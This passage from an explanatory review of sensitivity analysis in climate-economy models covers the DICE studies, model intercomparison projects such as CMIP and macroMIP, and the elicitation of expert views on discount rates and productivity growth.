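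Emissions behave more strangely. Four standard deviations of extra productivity growth raise them more than fivefold, but six raise them by only 29 percent.

Anderson and colleagues then varied all eight inputs together, using Nordhaus's probability distributions, and ranked them by Borgonovo's delta. For the social cost of carbon, the top three were the damage coefficient (which sets how much output a given amount of warming destroys), climate sensitivity and productivity growth. This is close to what Nordhaus had found. For emissions, productivity growth still came first, but several inputs that had looked negligible in his tests had a visible effect.

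In DICE, interactions between pairs of inputs accounted for 42 percent of the variance in the social cost of carbon and 61 percent of the variance in emissions. These shares are much larger than the 7 percent that interactions accounted for in the AI productivity formula.

Anderson and colleagues also dropped Nordhaus's shortlist and let all 51 of DICE's inputs vary by 10 percent either way, with every value in that range equally likely. They ran the model 10,000 times. The table gives the ranks of seven inputs for each of five outputs.

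| Input | Social cost of carbon, 2005 | Emissions, 2105 | Temperature, 2105 | Optimal carbon tax, 2015 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's weight in production | 1 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Damage exponent | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Climate sensitivity | 3 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| $\eta$ | 4 | 11 | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| Initial productivity | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Pure time preference, $\rho$ | 9 | 15 | 29 | 10 | 6 |
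| Productivity growth | 11 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 7 |

None of Nordhaus's eight inputs is the most influential for any output, and three never rank in the top ten. He did not include the damage exponent, which sets how steeply losses rise with temperature, but it ranks first for two outputs. He also left out capital's weight in production. Modellers tend to take numbers like this as given because they can estimate them from economic statistics, and they tend to test more speculative inputs instead.

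Which input matters most depends on the output being studied. The input rankings for the social cost of carbon and the carbon tax are nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.96, as expected, since an optimal tax equals the social cost of carbon. The rankings for temperature and total utility (DICE's measure of the welfare of all generations) have a correlation of only 0.55. A climate scientist studying temperature and an economist studying utility could therefore both analyze DICE correctly and reach different priorities for research.

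Total utility is the output on which $\eta$ has by far the largest effect, and Anderson and colleagues take this as support for the importance of discounting. This support is weaker than it looks, because utility in DICE depends on consumption raised to the power $1-\eta$, so changing $\eta$ changes the units of the output as well as the value of the future. $\eta$'s fourth-place ranking for the social cost of carbon is better evidence of how much discounting matters, because that output is in dollars.

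The ranks also depend on the 10 percent ranges. Pure time preference varies only between 1.35 and 1.65 percent, and $\eta$ between 1.8 and 2.2. Stern's values of 0.1 percent and 1 are far outside these ranges, so the ninth-place rank of $\rho$ has almost no bearing on the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus. Anderson and colleagues chose equal percentages to represent a modeller who doesn't yet know which inputs to investigate. They got similar results with ranges of 5 and 20 percent, but Stern's values are well outside even the 20 percent ranges.

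### How the ranking changes with climate policy

Butler, Reed and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models*, took policies that DICE had already produced, held them fixed and measured how far the costs could stray if the inputs turned out to be wrong. DICE normally solves for the best policy given its inputs, so they built a version that simulates a given policy without searching for a better one.

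Patrick Reed presented early results from this project in *Sobol's Method and the DICE Model* (2012). He varied 31 inputs across more than eight million combinations and calculated Sobol indices under four policies. The table shows the indices for the present value of total costs, meaning climate damage plus the cost of cutting emissions. Each cell gives the first-order index, then the total index, both in percent. A dash means Reed gives no figure.

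| Input | Little early action | DICE's optimum | Limit CO₂ to double | Limit warming to 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage exponent | 11 / 59 | 11 / 45 | 10 / 34 | – |
| Climate sensitivity | 8 / 46 | 11 / 43 | 13 / 38 | 9 / 18 |
| Savings rate | 6 / 38 | 13 / 41 | 21 / 44 | 34 / 48 |
| Initial productivity growth | 4 / 31 | 4 / 23 | – | – |
| Initial price of clean substitute | – | – | – | 9 / 14 |

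With little early action, the damage exponent acts mostly through its interactions with other inputs. In the damage function, raising the exponent from 2 to 3 multiplies damage by the temperature rise, so it doubles the loss at 2 degrees of warming and quadruples it at 4 degrees. The exponent's effect therefore depends on how much the world warms, which depends on climate sensitivity, economic growth and the policy.

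Under the strictest policy, by contrast, the savings rate alone accounts for a third of the variance, and the price of the technology that replaces fossil fuels is also among the main inputs. The research that would make climate costs more predictable therefore depends on which policy the world follows. Butler and colleagues found that the ranking of inputs also changes over time and with the type of cost. They criticise letting experts shorten the list of inputs before the analysis, because in their results the shortlist hid important inputs and interactions.

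A companion paper by the same team, *Inaction and climate stabilization uncertainties lead to severe economic risks* (2014), examined a policy that limits carbon dioxide to double its pre-industrial level. With every input at its standard value, the policy and the remaining damage cost $1.2 trillion. More than 90 percent of the sampled combinations cost more than that, and the worst cost over $60 trillion. The team sampled ranges of inputs without claiming to know how likely each combination was, so the 90 percent is not a probability. It does show that the standard run is near the low end of the costs DICE can produce.

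Butler and colleagues also found that climate damage responded too little to the inputs that describe the climate, which looked like a fault in the model. When an input that ought to matter doesn't, the equations may be wrong, so sensitivity analysis can help find errors in a model as well as choose research priorities.

### Cheaper methods and more outputs

Eight million runs are possible with DICE because it is small. For slower models, Harenberg, Marelli and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty quantification and global sensitivity analysis for economic models*, recommend polynomial chaos expansion, an emulator that approximates the output by a weighted sum of polynomials in the inputs:

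$$Y \approx c_0 + \sum_j c_j \psi_j(x).$$

Each polynomial $\psi_j$ has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the others, so the variance of $Y$ is the sum of the squared weights $c_j^2$. To get an input's first-order index, the analyst adds the squared weights of the polynomials that contain only that input and divides by the total. Once the emulator fits, the analyst can compute the indices without running the model again. Harenberg and colleagues tried the method on a standard business-cycle model, which does not include the climate.

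Miftakhova (2020), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Optimal Climate Policies*, applied the same technique to DICE and reached a similar conclusion to Butler and colleagues. Testing only some of the inputs, or testing them only around a single point, gave an unreliable picture of the model's uncertainty. She also found that results that seem to conflict with economic theory can agree with it once the analyst handles the model's structure carefully.

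More recent methods analyze whole emissions paths. Fontana, Tavoni and Vantini (2024), in *Global sensitivity and domain-selective testing for functional-valued responses*, measure how inputs affect an entire curve over time, so the analyst doesn't have to pick one year. *Global sensitivity analysis of integrated assessment models with multivariate outputs* uses optimal transport, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The paper applies this method to RICE50+, a larger climate-economy model, where the main drivers of uncertainty again differed between climate policies.

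### Differences that no input captures

All these studies take a model's equations as given. DICE's equations leave things out, and some of the omissions affect its results more than most of its inputs do. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, reviews a version of DICE with five climate tipping points that can trigger one another, including the melting of the Greenland ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. Adding them raised the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. The length of the time step also matters. Earlier versions of DICE used ten-year steps, which made the optimal carbon tax up to about 50 percent higher than yearly steps did.

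A model's structure can also determine how much an input matters. In several climate-economy models, warming follows emissions after a much longer delay than climate science supports. Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger (2024), in *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling*, quote a 2021 study by Simon Dietz and colleagues which found that this delay exaggerates the importance of the discount rate. It therefore also made the ethical argument about that rate seem more important than it was. Each extra decade before the damage arrives reduces its present value by 13 percent at Stern's rate and by 39 percent at a 5 percent rate, so the ratio between the two valuations grows by about 42 percent.

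Seeing the effect of model structure requires comparing models. Modellers can do this by running several models on the same inputs. In *Synthesis of Evidence Yields High Social Cost of Carbon*, Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) instead collected estimates of the social cost of carbon published over 20 years and asked experts what they thought of them. The experts believed the estimates were too low because researchers had tried too few model structures, left out some kinds of damage and used discount rates that were too high.

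Moore and colleagues then trained a random forest, a statistical method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict an estimate from the features of the model behind it. This was in effect an emulator of the whole literature. When they gave it the mix of structures and discount rates that the experts considered appropriate, it produced a median of $185 per ton of carbon dioxide and a mean of $284. The 5th and 95th percentiles were $32 and $874. The mean is higher than the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate.

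For comparison, Nordhaus's $28.10 per ton of carbon equals less than $8 per ton of carbon dioxide. His figure is in 2005 dollars and applies to emissions 15 years earlier, but those differences explain only a small part of the gap. However, Moore and colleagues have not shown that $284 is correct. A random forest can only recombine what modellers have already published, so it omits any kind of damage that nobody has modelled. Because the new distribution uses the experts' preferred discount rates, it also reflects their ethical views as well as their knowledge of economics and the climate.

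### Factual and ethical inputs

Some inputs to these models are factual. Climate sensitivity, for example, has a true value that satellites, ocean measurements and evidence from past climates can help to estimate. Cai cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate of 3°C, with a two-thirds chance that the true value is between 2.5 and 4°C. More data should narrow that range, but no measurement can determine how much weight the present generation ought to give to people not yet born.

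When experts disagree about the present value of a future loss, much of the disagreement can come from the ethical choice of a discount rate. Suppose that the loss is equally likely to be $500 or $2,000, that half the experts use Stern's 1.4 percent and half use 5 percent, and that views on the loss and the rate are independent. If the loss is 100 years away, the discount rate accounts for 86 percent of the variance in the logarithm of its present value, and perfect knowledge of the loss would remove only the other 14 percent. If the loss is 20 years away, the rate accounts for 20 percent, and better data on the size of the loss would settle most of the disagreement.

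The line between the two kinds of input is not always clear. In the Ramsey formula, $g$ is a forecast, while $\rho$ and $\eta$ can be either descriptions or judgements. Nordhaus chose values that match observable market returns, but whether a government should use those returns to weigh the interests of future generations is also an ethical question. Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about which values to use and whether to base them on market returns.

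A sensitivity analysis can easily hide this. If the analyst gives $\rho$ a probability distribution and averages over it along with the other inputs, the result mixes ethical positions in proportions that perhaps nobody would defend. The analyst can instead fix the ethical inputs, decompose the remaining variance, and repeat this for each position. A US government working group did something similar when it calculated the social cost of carbon at discount rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent, so a reader who rejects one rate can use the estimate for another.

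Whether a parameter is a factual or an ethical matter can depend on how the model is used. Korinek and Suh's formula for growth after full automation, $(A-\rho-\delta)/\eta$, contains both disputed parameters, $\rho$ and $\eta$. With Korinek and Suh's values for $A$ and $\delta$, Stern's $\rho$ and $\eta$ would give growth of about 40 percent a year, while Nordhaus's, with $\eta$ at 2, would give about 19 percent. A growth forecast depends on how much people will actually save, so evidence about saving can settle which values to use. But a government using the same model to decide whether to give up some of that growth for a lower risk of catastrophe would also have to decide how much future people's welfare should count.

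## How do model comparison projects separate inputs from model structure?

In a model intercomparison project (MIP), the organisers prescribe the inputs, and several teams run their own models on them and report the same output variables. Any differences between the results should then come from the models' structure.

### From protocol to database

*Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios* (Fujimori, Krey and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence that most recent model intercomparison projects for integrated assessment models follow. The organisers choose a research question and write a protocol, which lists the scenarios all teams must run and the variables they must report. The protocol also sets the harmonised inputs, such as a common population path. Each team then runs its own model and submits the results in a common format.

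The organisers then check that each model's figures for recent years match historical statistics, that its near-term projections are feasible (a nuclear plant can't open next year unless construction is well under way), and that subcategories add up to their totals. After publishing their paper, they release the data in a public database, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) can use it in its reports.

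Giving teams the same data is not enough to harmonise their models, as Schivley, Barone and colleagues (2025) found in *Process and Policy Insights from an Intercomparison of Open Electricity System Capacity*, which compared four models of the US electricity system. The results differed at first, mostly because of errors in the inputs, settings that teams had not meant to vary, and small differences in how the models treated investment periods and plant retirements. Once the teams had fixed these, total system cost varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 percent across the models, both under current policies and on a path to net-zero emissions. Before the corrections, an outsider could easily have mistaken the differences for disagreement about how power systems work.

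The four models agree closely partly because the teams kept adjusting them until no large, unexplained differences remained. All four also solve the same problem, finding the cheapest set of power plants that meets demand. Models of different kinds might not agree as closely.

*Model Evaluation for Policy Insights* (Huntington, 2021) recounts that economists were already comparing models of the US economy in the early 1970s. The Energy Modeling Forum started at Stanford University in 1976 and published its first study in 1977, on how much a restricted energy supply would reduce long-run economic output. An important factor was how easily firms could substitute labour and capital for energy. The organisers used a simple benchmark model to show how the loss depended on this parameter, which helped officials understand why the larger models disagreed.

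By 1993 the Forum was comparing ten models of the cost of controlling carbon emissions. Projects funded by the European Union have since become the main source of such comparisons. Climate scientists have a much larger programme for comparing models of the physics of the atmosphere and oceans, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), now in its seventh phase. *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that this phase involves hundreds of scientists at dozens of institutions.

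### Six climate-economy models with the same uncertain inputs

A typical MIP runs each model on a handful of scenarios, so it shows how far the models differ but not how uncertain each one's results are. Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, measured both. They used six models:

- DICE, which treats the world as a single economy
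- FUND, which estimates climate damage separately for 16 regions
- GCAM, which has detailed energy and farming sectors
- IGSM, which links a model of many industries to a full simulation of the climate
- MERGE and WITCH, which combine a model of long-run growth with a detailed energy system

The team wanted inputs that mattered, that every model could vary and that had a usable probability distribution. They chose population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity.

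Some of the models were too slow to run many thousands of times, so the team used a grid. Each modelling group started from its own baseline and gave each input five values, which made 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 runs. Population growth and growth in output per person each moved by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 percentage points a year. Climate sensitivity moved by −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3°C. (The baselines were all close to 3°C, so the lowest setting meant a planet that hardly warms at all. Some models could not handle this, and their groups skipped it or used another low value.)

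The team then fitted an emulator, which they call a surface response function, to each model's results:

$$Y = \alpha_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{3}\beta_i u_i + \sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j\le i}\gamma_{ij}u_iu_j.$$

Here $u_i$ is the change in input $i$ from the baseline, $\beta_i$ is its direct effect, and the $\gamma_{ij}$ terms allow for curvature and interactions. This simple formula explained more than 99.5 percent of the variance in each model's 2100 temperatures.

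The team took the probability distributions from outside the models. For population growth, they used demographers' projections, with a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points a year. For climate sensitivity, they used a published estimate that combined several kinds of evidence. They found no suitable distribution for long-run productivity growth, so they surveyed economists. Thirteen gave complete answers, and the team settled on a standard deviation of 1.12 points a year, which is very wide. Over 90 years, one standard deviation of extra productivity growth makes people about 2.7 times as rich, while one of extra population growth makes the population only about 1.2 times as large.

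Finally, the team drew a million combinations of the three inputs and ran them through each emulator. The law of total variance splits the results as it split the growth forecasts, with models in place of forecasters. The average variance within a model measures uncertainty about the inputs, and the variance of the models' means measures differences between models. For warming by 2100, the models' means have a standard deviation of 0.26°C, compared with 0.95°C for all the results together. Gillingham and colleagues report this as a ratio of about a quarter. The share of variance is the square of that ratio, so differences between models account for only 7 percent of the variance in warming.

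| Output | Standard deviation of model means ÷ total standard deviation | Models' share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output, 2100 | 0.14 | 2% |
| CO₂ concentration, 2100 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Warming, 2100 | 0.26 | 7% |
| Population, 2100 | 0.28 | 8% |
| CO₂ emissions, 2100 | 0.38 | 14% |
| Climate damage, 2100 (three models) | 0.45 | 20% |
| Social cost of carbon, 2020 (three models) | 0.80 | 64% |

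For every output except the social cost of carbon, the three input parameters mattered more than the choice of model. The spread of several models' central forecasts can therefore understate uncertainty, although climate assessments commonly use it as a measure. For warming, that spread is less than a third of the full uncertainty from the three parameters and six models.

### When does structure matter more?

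Some of the low shares result from the study's design. The team had planned to harmonise a productivity parameter, but the models represent technology so differently that they could not find a comparable one. Each group instead adjusted its own technology settings until output per person grew faster or slower by the prescribed amount. This left little room for the models to differ on output, so the 2 percent share for output is weak evidence about their equations. The 8 percent share for population also has little to do with equations, because most of the models take population as given and the groups kept their own baselines.

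Those baselines were also close together. Gillingham and colleagues think this is probably because modellers had revised their models after earlier comparisons. If so, the models differ little partly because modellers check their results against each other's.

The calculation also counts only differences between the models' averages. Suppose that faster growth adds a degree of warming in one model and removes a degree in another, and that slower growth does the opposite in each. The two averages are equal, so the models' share of the variance is zero, even though growth has opposite effects in the two models. In Sobol's decomposition, the table gives first-order indices for the choice of model, and interactions between that choice and the inputs count as parameter uncertainty.

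The six models respond differently to the same inputs. An extra degree of climate sensitivity adds about 0.4°C to warming by 2100 in the least responsive model and nearly 1°C in the most responsive. The models' median forecasts of warming are all between 3.6 and 4.2°C, but their 99th percentiles range from 5.6°C in WITCH to 7.2°C in MERGE. The choice of model therefore matters more to someone planning for the worst case than the 7 percent suggests.

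The wide range for productivity growth also reduces the models' share of the variance, but not by enough to overturn the result for warming. When the team widened that range by half, the standard deviation of warming rose by about 28 percent, which implies that productivity growth accounts for roughly half of the parameter variance. Halving the range would raise the models' share of total variance from 7 to about 12 percent.

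The median social cost of carbon, by contrast, differs widely between models. It is about $18 per ton of carbon dioxide in DICE, $15 in WITCH and $2 in FUND, mainly because FUND has a different damage function. The study did not vary the damage parameters, since half the models have no damage function. The damage exponent, which Anderson and colleagues varied as a parameter of DICE, therefore counts here as part of the model's structure. If the team had been able to vary damage within each model, some of the 64 percent attributed to structure would have been attributed to parameters instead. A comparison project can harmonise only the inputs that its models have in common, so many of the largest differences between them count as structure.

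With only three models, FUND alone can largely determine the result for the social cost of carbon. The figure for climate damage is also doubtful, because the grid reached only the 83rd percentile of productivity growth and the emulators had to extrapolate beyond that. When the team checked the emulators against a million runs of the full FUND model, the emulator's standard deviation was within about 1 percent of the true value for most outputs, but the error for damage was 44 percent.

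### How the sources of uncertainty change over time

Climate models have another source of spread, because the weather and oceans fluctuate even when nothing pushes the climate to change. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, separated this internal variability from the effects of the choice of model and of future emissions. They took 15 models from CMIP's third phase, each run under three emissions scenarios, and fitted a smooth curve to each of the 45 temperature projections. The total variance at time $t$ is

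$$T(t) = V + M(t) + S(t).$$

- Internal variability, $V$, is the variance of the yearly temperatures around their smooth curve, averaged over the models. Hawkins and Sutton treat it as constant.
- Model uncertainty, $M(t)$, is the variance between the models' curves within a scenario, averaged over the scenarios.
- Scenario uncertainty, $S(t)$, is the variance between the scenarios' average curves.

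For example, suppose two models project 1.5 and 2.5°C of warming under low emissions, and 3 and 5°C under high emissions. The variance between models is 0.25 in the low scenario and 1 in the high one, so $M$ is 0.625. The scenario averages are 2 and 4°C, so $S$ is 1. Leaving out internal variability, the choice of model accounts for 38 percent of the variance and the scenario for 62 percent. (About 4 points of the models' 38 percent are an interaction, because the models differ more when emissions are high.)

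Each source's share of the uncertainty changes with the time horizon. For the first decade of a forecast, internal variability accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the uncertainty about temperature in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty is the largest source almost everywhere and accounts for more than 70 percent of the variance at high latitudes. By the ninth decade, scenario uncertainty is the largest source over much of the globe.

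Natural fluctuations stay about the same size while the other two sources of uncertainty grow. The models differ more as the warming they simulate increases. Because the climate responds slowly, the choice of emissions scenario makes very little difference for the first 30 years or so. Better models can therefore greatly improve a forecast for 40 years ahead, but at 90 years much of the uncertainty is about how much people will emit, and climate research cannot reduce that uncertainty.

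The method works less well for small regions, where a slow natural fluctuation can appear as a trend in a smooth curve. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) checked the method in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, using seven models, each run 16 to 100 times from slightly different starting conditions. The possible error was below 20 percent for the whole globe but up to 50 percent for places such as the British Isles.

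Lehner and colleagues also found that model uncertainty was larger in CMIP's sixth phase than in its fifth, so newer models had not brought the projections closer together. Each source's share of the variance also depends on the output. In the sixth phase, the choice of model still accounted for more than 60 percent of the variance in global rainfall projections for the last decade of the century.

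Scenario uncertainty depends on which scenarios the organisers choose, and nobody assigns them probabilities. The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC) reports in *Scenarios for CMIP7* that the highest emissions path for the new phase is lower than in earlier sets, and that the lowest no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C. Narrowing the range of scenarios reduces their share of the variance even if the climate models stay the same.

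Lehner and colleagues point out that "model uncertainty" ($M$) in CMIP mixes differences in parameters with differences in structure, because every team chooses its own parameter values. Gillingham and colleagues could harmonise climate sensitivity because it was an input to the models they compared, but in CMIP it results from each model's simulated physics. The same scientific disagreement can therefore count as parameter uncertainty in one study and model uncertainty in the other.

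### Models with common ancestors

All these calculations treat the models as a random sample of all possible models, but in practice researchers use the models they can get. Hawkins and Sutton chose their 15 models because data were available for all three scenarios. Climate modelling centres also borrow code from one another, and economists borrow equations. DICE, MERGE and WITCH all use the same basic theory of economic growth, and DICE and WITCH have similar damage functions.

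Related models tend to have similar errors. Suppose 15 models have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. On average, the variance between the models is then half the variance of their errors. Averaging all 15 reduces the error about as much as averaging two models with independent errors would. An error that all the models share does not add to the spread between them.

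Tebaldi (2026) discusses a possible mistake of this kind in *Climate Impacts in Scenarios*. The models that produce emissions scenarios generally leave out the effects of climate change on the economy and on land. Severe damage could shrink the economy and reduce emissions, so the highest scenarios may be too high. The lowest scenarios may be too low because warming could make forests and soils remove less carbon.

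Participation is also uneven. Of the 1,336 scenarios in the IPCC's sixth assessment, 937 (70 percent) came from MIPs, and Fujimori and colleagues report that European projects dominated these. A team usually has to join the project's consortium to take part in an EU-funded comparison. Modellers in China, India and Brazil have contributed much less, although China and Brazil have well-established teams. A scenario reflects its author's judgement about what is plausible or desirable, so the database may give too much weight to European views.

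Fujimori and colleagues propose a platform open to any team with an integrated assessment model. They describe it as having five steps but set out only four:

1. Researchers propose a comparison to a central body, perhaps the IAMC, which decides whether to endorse it.
2. A steering committee publishes a draft protocol, and anyone can suggest changes before the runs begin.
3. Any team can register its model, run the protocol and submit results to a shared database for vetting.
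4. The committee publishes its findings and releases the data.

The public review could be especially useful, because outsiders may notice an assumption that all the regular participants share. But the platform would need more staff and money, and Fujimori and colleagues expect the quality of models and results to vary. The platform also would not guarantee that the models are independent, since a new team may well start from an existing one.

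### A comparison project for macroeconomic models

A newer project, macroMIP, compares models of how floods, heatwaves and other disasters affect the wider economy. These models differ much more than the four electricity models did. The University of Hamburg's *macro-economic Multimodel Intercomparison Project on indirect economic impacts of extreme events (macroMIP)* sets out the plan, which came from a workshop in Bergen in June 2025.

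At the workshop, Benjamin Blanz presented a trial in which two models simulated the same earthquake in Romania. One was an agent-based model, which simulates the behaviour of individual households and firms. In its simulation, Romania lost 4 percent of GDP in the first months, while neighbouring countries gained from the demand for rebuilding. The other was GRACE, a general equilibrium model, which finds the prices at which supply equals demand in every market. It produced a much smaller loss and a different set of winners and losers.

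Inputs are hard to separate from model structure partly because some models calculate the pace of reconstruction, while others need it as an input. Blanz suggested taking the recovery path from a model that calculates it and using it as an input for the others. This would make the results easier to compare, but it would also remove one of the differences the project is meant to study.

The plan is to give every model the same shock, such as a set percentage loss of labour, land or capital, and compare the effects on GDP and individual industries. It has one protocol for sudden disasters and another for lasting stresses such as persistent heat. Some modellers at the workshop objected that identical shocks could oversimplify the more complex models and hide what makes them useful. A comparison of AI impact models, which nobody appears to have run yet, would face the same problem.

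The University of Hamburg reported that nine groups from seven countries had run 13 models in the first round by July 2026. The project's web page also lists 13 models, but five are versions of one model, GTAP, from the University of Melbourne. A simple average of the 13 would give GTAP 38 percent of the weight. The next round will replace the standard shocks with projections of climate impacts such as crop losses and heat stress, which teams will first have to translate into terms their models can use.

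## How are parameter values obtained from experts?

Gillingham and colleagues compared six models and based the range for productivity growth, the most influential input, on the judgement of just thirteen economists. People who model AI's impact often have to rely on judgement too, because nobody has decades of data on how far AI will spread or how much work it will take over.

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probability distributions from experts. According to *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise it in 1975 and found that its experts differed widely. Analysts have argued ever since about how to check and combine experts' answers.

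### From a question to a distribution

The analyst first has to define the quantity. "AI adoption", for example, is too vague. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, or 32 percent weighted by number of employees. Korinek and colleagues put adoption in mid-2026 at only 10 percent, because in their model adoption means the share of suitable work that people do with AI, and firms that have adopted AI use it for only some of that work.

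After testing the questions on a few people, the analyst trains the experts in probability and interviews them. Each expert usually gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The expert thinks the true value is equally likely to be above or below the 50th percentile, or median, and has a 90 percent chance of being between the other two. Many analysts also ask for written reasons, as Karger and colleagues did in their survey of economists. These reasons can show whether two experts disagree or have merely read the question differently.

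Three percentiles don't determine a distribution, so the analyst has to choose its shape. Suppose an expert's percentiles for AI's addition to annual growth are 0.1, 1 and 10 percentage points. One analyst spreads the probability evenly between neighbouring percentiles, over a total range of 0 to 11. Another fits a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail. Both distributions match the expert's answers exactly, but the variance is about 12 for the first and 43 for the second. The choice of curve could therefore change which input a sensitivity analysis ranks as most important. It helps to show experts the fitted curve and let them correct it, but few people have firm views about the shape of a tail.

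Combining several experts' estimates raises a similar problem. Suppose the two forecasters who expect growth of 2 and 4 percent, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, both have bell-shaped distributions. Averaging their percentiles gives one bell curve around 3 percent with a variance of 1, which removes their disagreement before the analysis starts. Averaging the distributions themselves keeps it and gives a variance of 2, the same total that the law of total variance gives.

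### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

An average can weight every expert equally, or give more weight to those who have shown they judge their own uncertainty well. In 1988 Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to do the second, which they called the classical model. Along with the questions of interest, the analyst asks calibration questions from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers to these, but the analyst does or will learn them before the study ends.

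Each expert gets a score for statistical accuracy. Suppose an expert gives 90 percent ranges for ten calibration questions. If the ranges are well calibrated, about one true value should fall outside them. In a simplified version, the score is the chance that well-calibrated ranges would miss at least as many true values as the expert's did. An expert with three misses scores 0.07, and an expert with five scores 0.002. The full version also checks how the true values fall on either side of the medians.

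An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the method also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. An expert with three misses and an information score of 1 gets a weight of 0.07. One with five misses and an information score of 3 gets 0.006, so the first expert has more than 90 percent of their combined weight. Colson and Cooke report that information scores typically differ by a factor of about three within a study, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so narrow ranges cannot make up for poor accuracy. Experts whose accuracy scores fall below a cutoff get no weight.

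The evidence for weighting experts by performance is fairly good. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that it improved predictions by 43 percent, compared with 29 percent for equal weights. In another test, analysts scored experts on some of the calibration questions and checked the weights on the rest, and performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. But both comparisons could use only questions with known answers, and Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

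Good calibration questions are hard to find for long-range AI forecasts. An expert who accurately forecasts next quarter's figure for AI use by firms may have no special knowledge of 2045. Colson and Cooke describe the ideal subject for expert elicitation as something like the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which scientists could measure in principle and for which they may have data from other species. AI that can do most human work has no close analogue that could provide such data. Its effects will also depend on what firms and governments choose to do, and Colson and Cooke note that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour.

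Repeated surveys could help a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly asks a standing group of experts about AI's progress, use and effects. As early forecasts come due, each expert builds a track record, though only on short-range questions.

### Economists on the discount rate

To the extent that pure time preference, $\rho$, is an ethical choice, no track record can show who is right about it. Analysts can still find out what experts think and how much they disagree. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, asked economists for each part of the Ramsey formula separately and for the discount rate they would recommend for public projects with effects over more than 100 years. They received 185 sets of numerical answers.

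| Quantity | Median | Mean | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of consumption per person, $g$ | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2 to 5% |
| Pure time preference, $\rho$ | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0 to 8% |
| $\eta$ | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2% | 2.4% | 0 to 6% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 0 to 10% |

The most common answer for $\rho$ was zero, but the mean was much higher, so the economists as a group did not share Stern's near-zero value. They agreed more on the discount rate itself. When asked for the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending, 77 percent gave a range that included 2 percent. Fifty-eight percent would accept Stern's 1.4 percent, and 31 percent would accept Nordhaus's 4.5 percent.

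Drupp and colleagues then put each economist's own values into the Ramsey formula, $\rho + \eta g$. The mean result was 3.48 percent, while the mean rate the same economists recommended was 2.27 percent. The calculated and recommended rates matched for only 36 of them. A $1,000 loss 100 years from now has a present value of $33 at 3.48 percent and $106 at 2.27 percent.

Many of the economists explained in their comments why they had departed from the formula. Some wanted a lower rate because future growth is uncertain or because nature will become scarcer relative to other goods. Others wanted a higher rate because governments could earn more by investing elsewhere. These are disagreements about model structure, and Drupp and colleagues could see them only because they asked for both the inputs and the result. A modeller who collected only $\rho$, $\eta$ and $g$ would have attributed to most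 of these economists a discount rate they did not hold.

### Keeping each expert's answers together

Hänsel, Drupp and Johansson (2020), in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, ran DICE once for each of the 173 economists who had given both $\rho$ and $\eta$, using that economist's values. They had first updated the model, including its climate equations and its estimate of climate damage. With Nordhaus's values of $\rho$ and $\eta$, the updated model gives an optimal warming of 2.0°C by 2100, compared with 3.5°C in his original version.

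The social cost of carbon in 2020 ranged from $21 to $528 per ton of carbon dioxide across the middle 95 percent of the runs. The whole range comes from disagreement about $\rho$ and $\eta$, because everything else in the model stayed the same. Optimal warming was below 2°C in 76 percent of the runs and below 1.5°C in 32 percent.

Hänsel and colleagues summarised the economists' views in two ways. Across the 173 results, the median warming was 1.8°C and the median carbon cost was $119. They also ran the model once with the median $\rho$ of 0.5 percent and the median $\eta$ of 1, which gave 1.4°C and $208. The second carbon cost is 75 percent higher than the first, although both procedures use the same answers.

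The Ramsey formula shows how such a gap can arise. Applied to the separate medians in the table, it gives 0.5 + 1 × 1.6 = 2.1 percent, but the median of the economists' individual results is 3 percent. This can happen even when the answers are unrelated to one another, because the distributions are skewed. Half of the economists put $\rho$ at 0.5 percent or less, while a few put it as high as 8 percent.

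Correlation between the answers also affects the whole spread of results. Suppose that growth is 2 percent and there are two experts. One chooses $\rho=0$ and $\eta=2$, and the other chooses $\rho=2$ percent and $\eta=1$, perhaps because both want to match a market return of 4 percent. They agree about the discount rate. If an analyst pools their answers and draws $\rho$ and $\eta$ separately, half of the draws will combine one expert's $\rho$ with the other's $\eta$. Those draws give discount rates of 2 and 6 percent, which neither expert believes, so the analyst would report a disagreement that doesn't exist.

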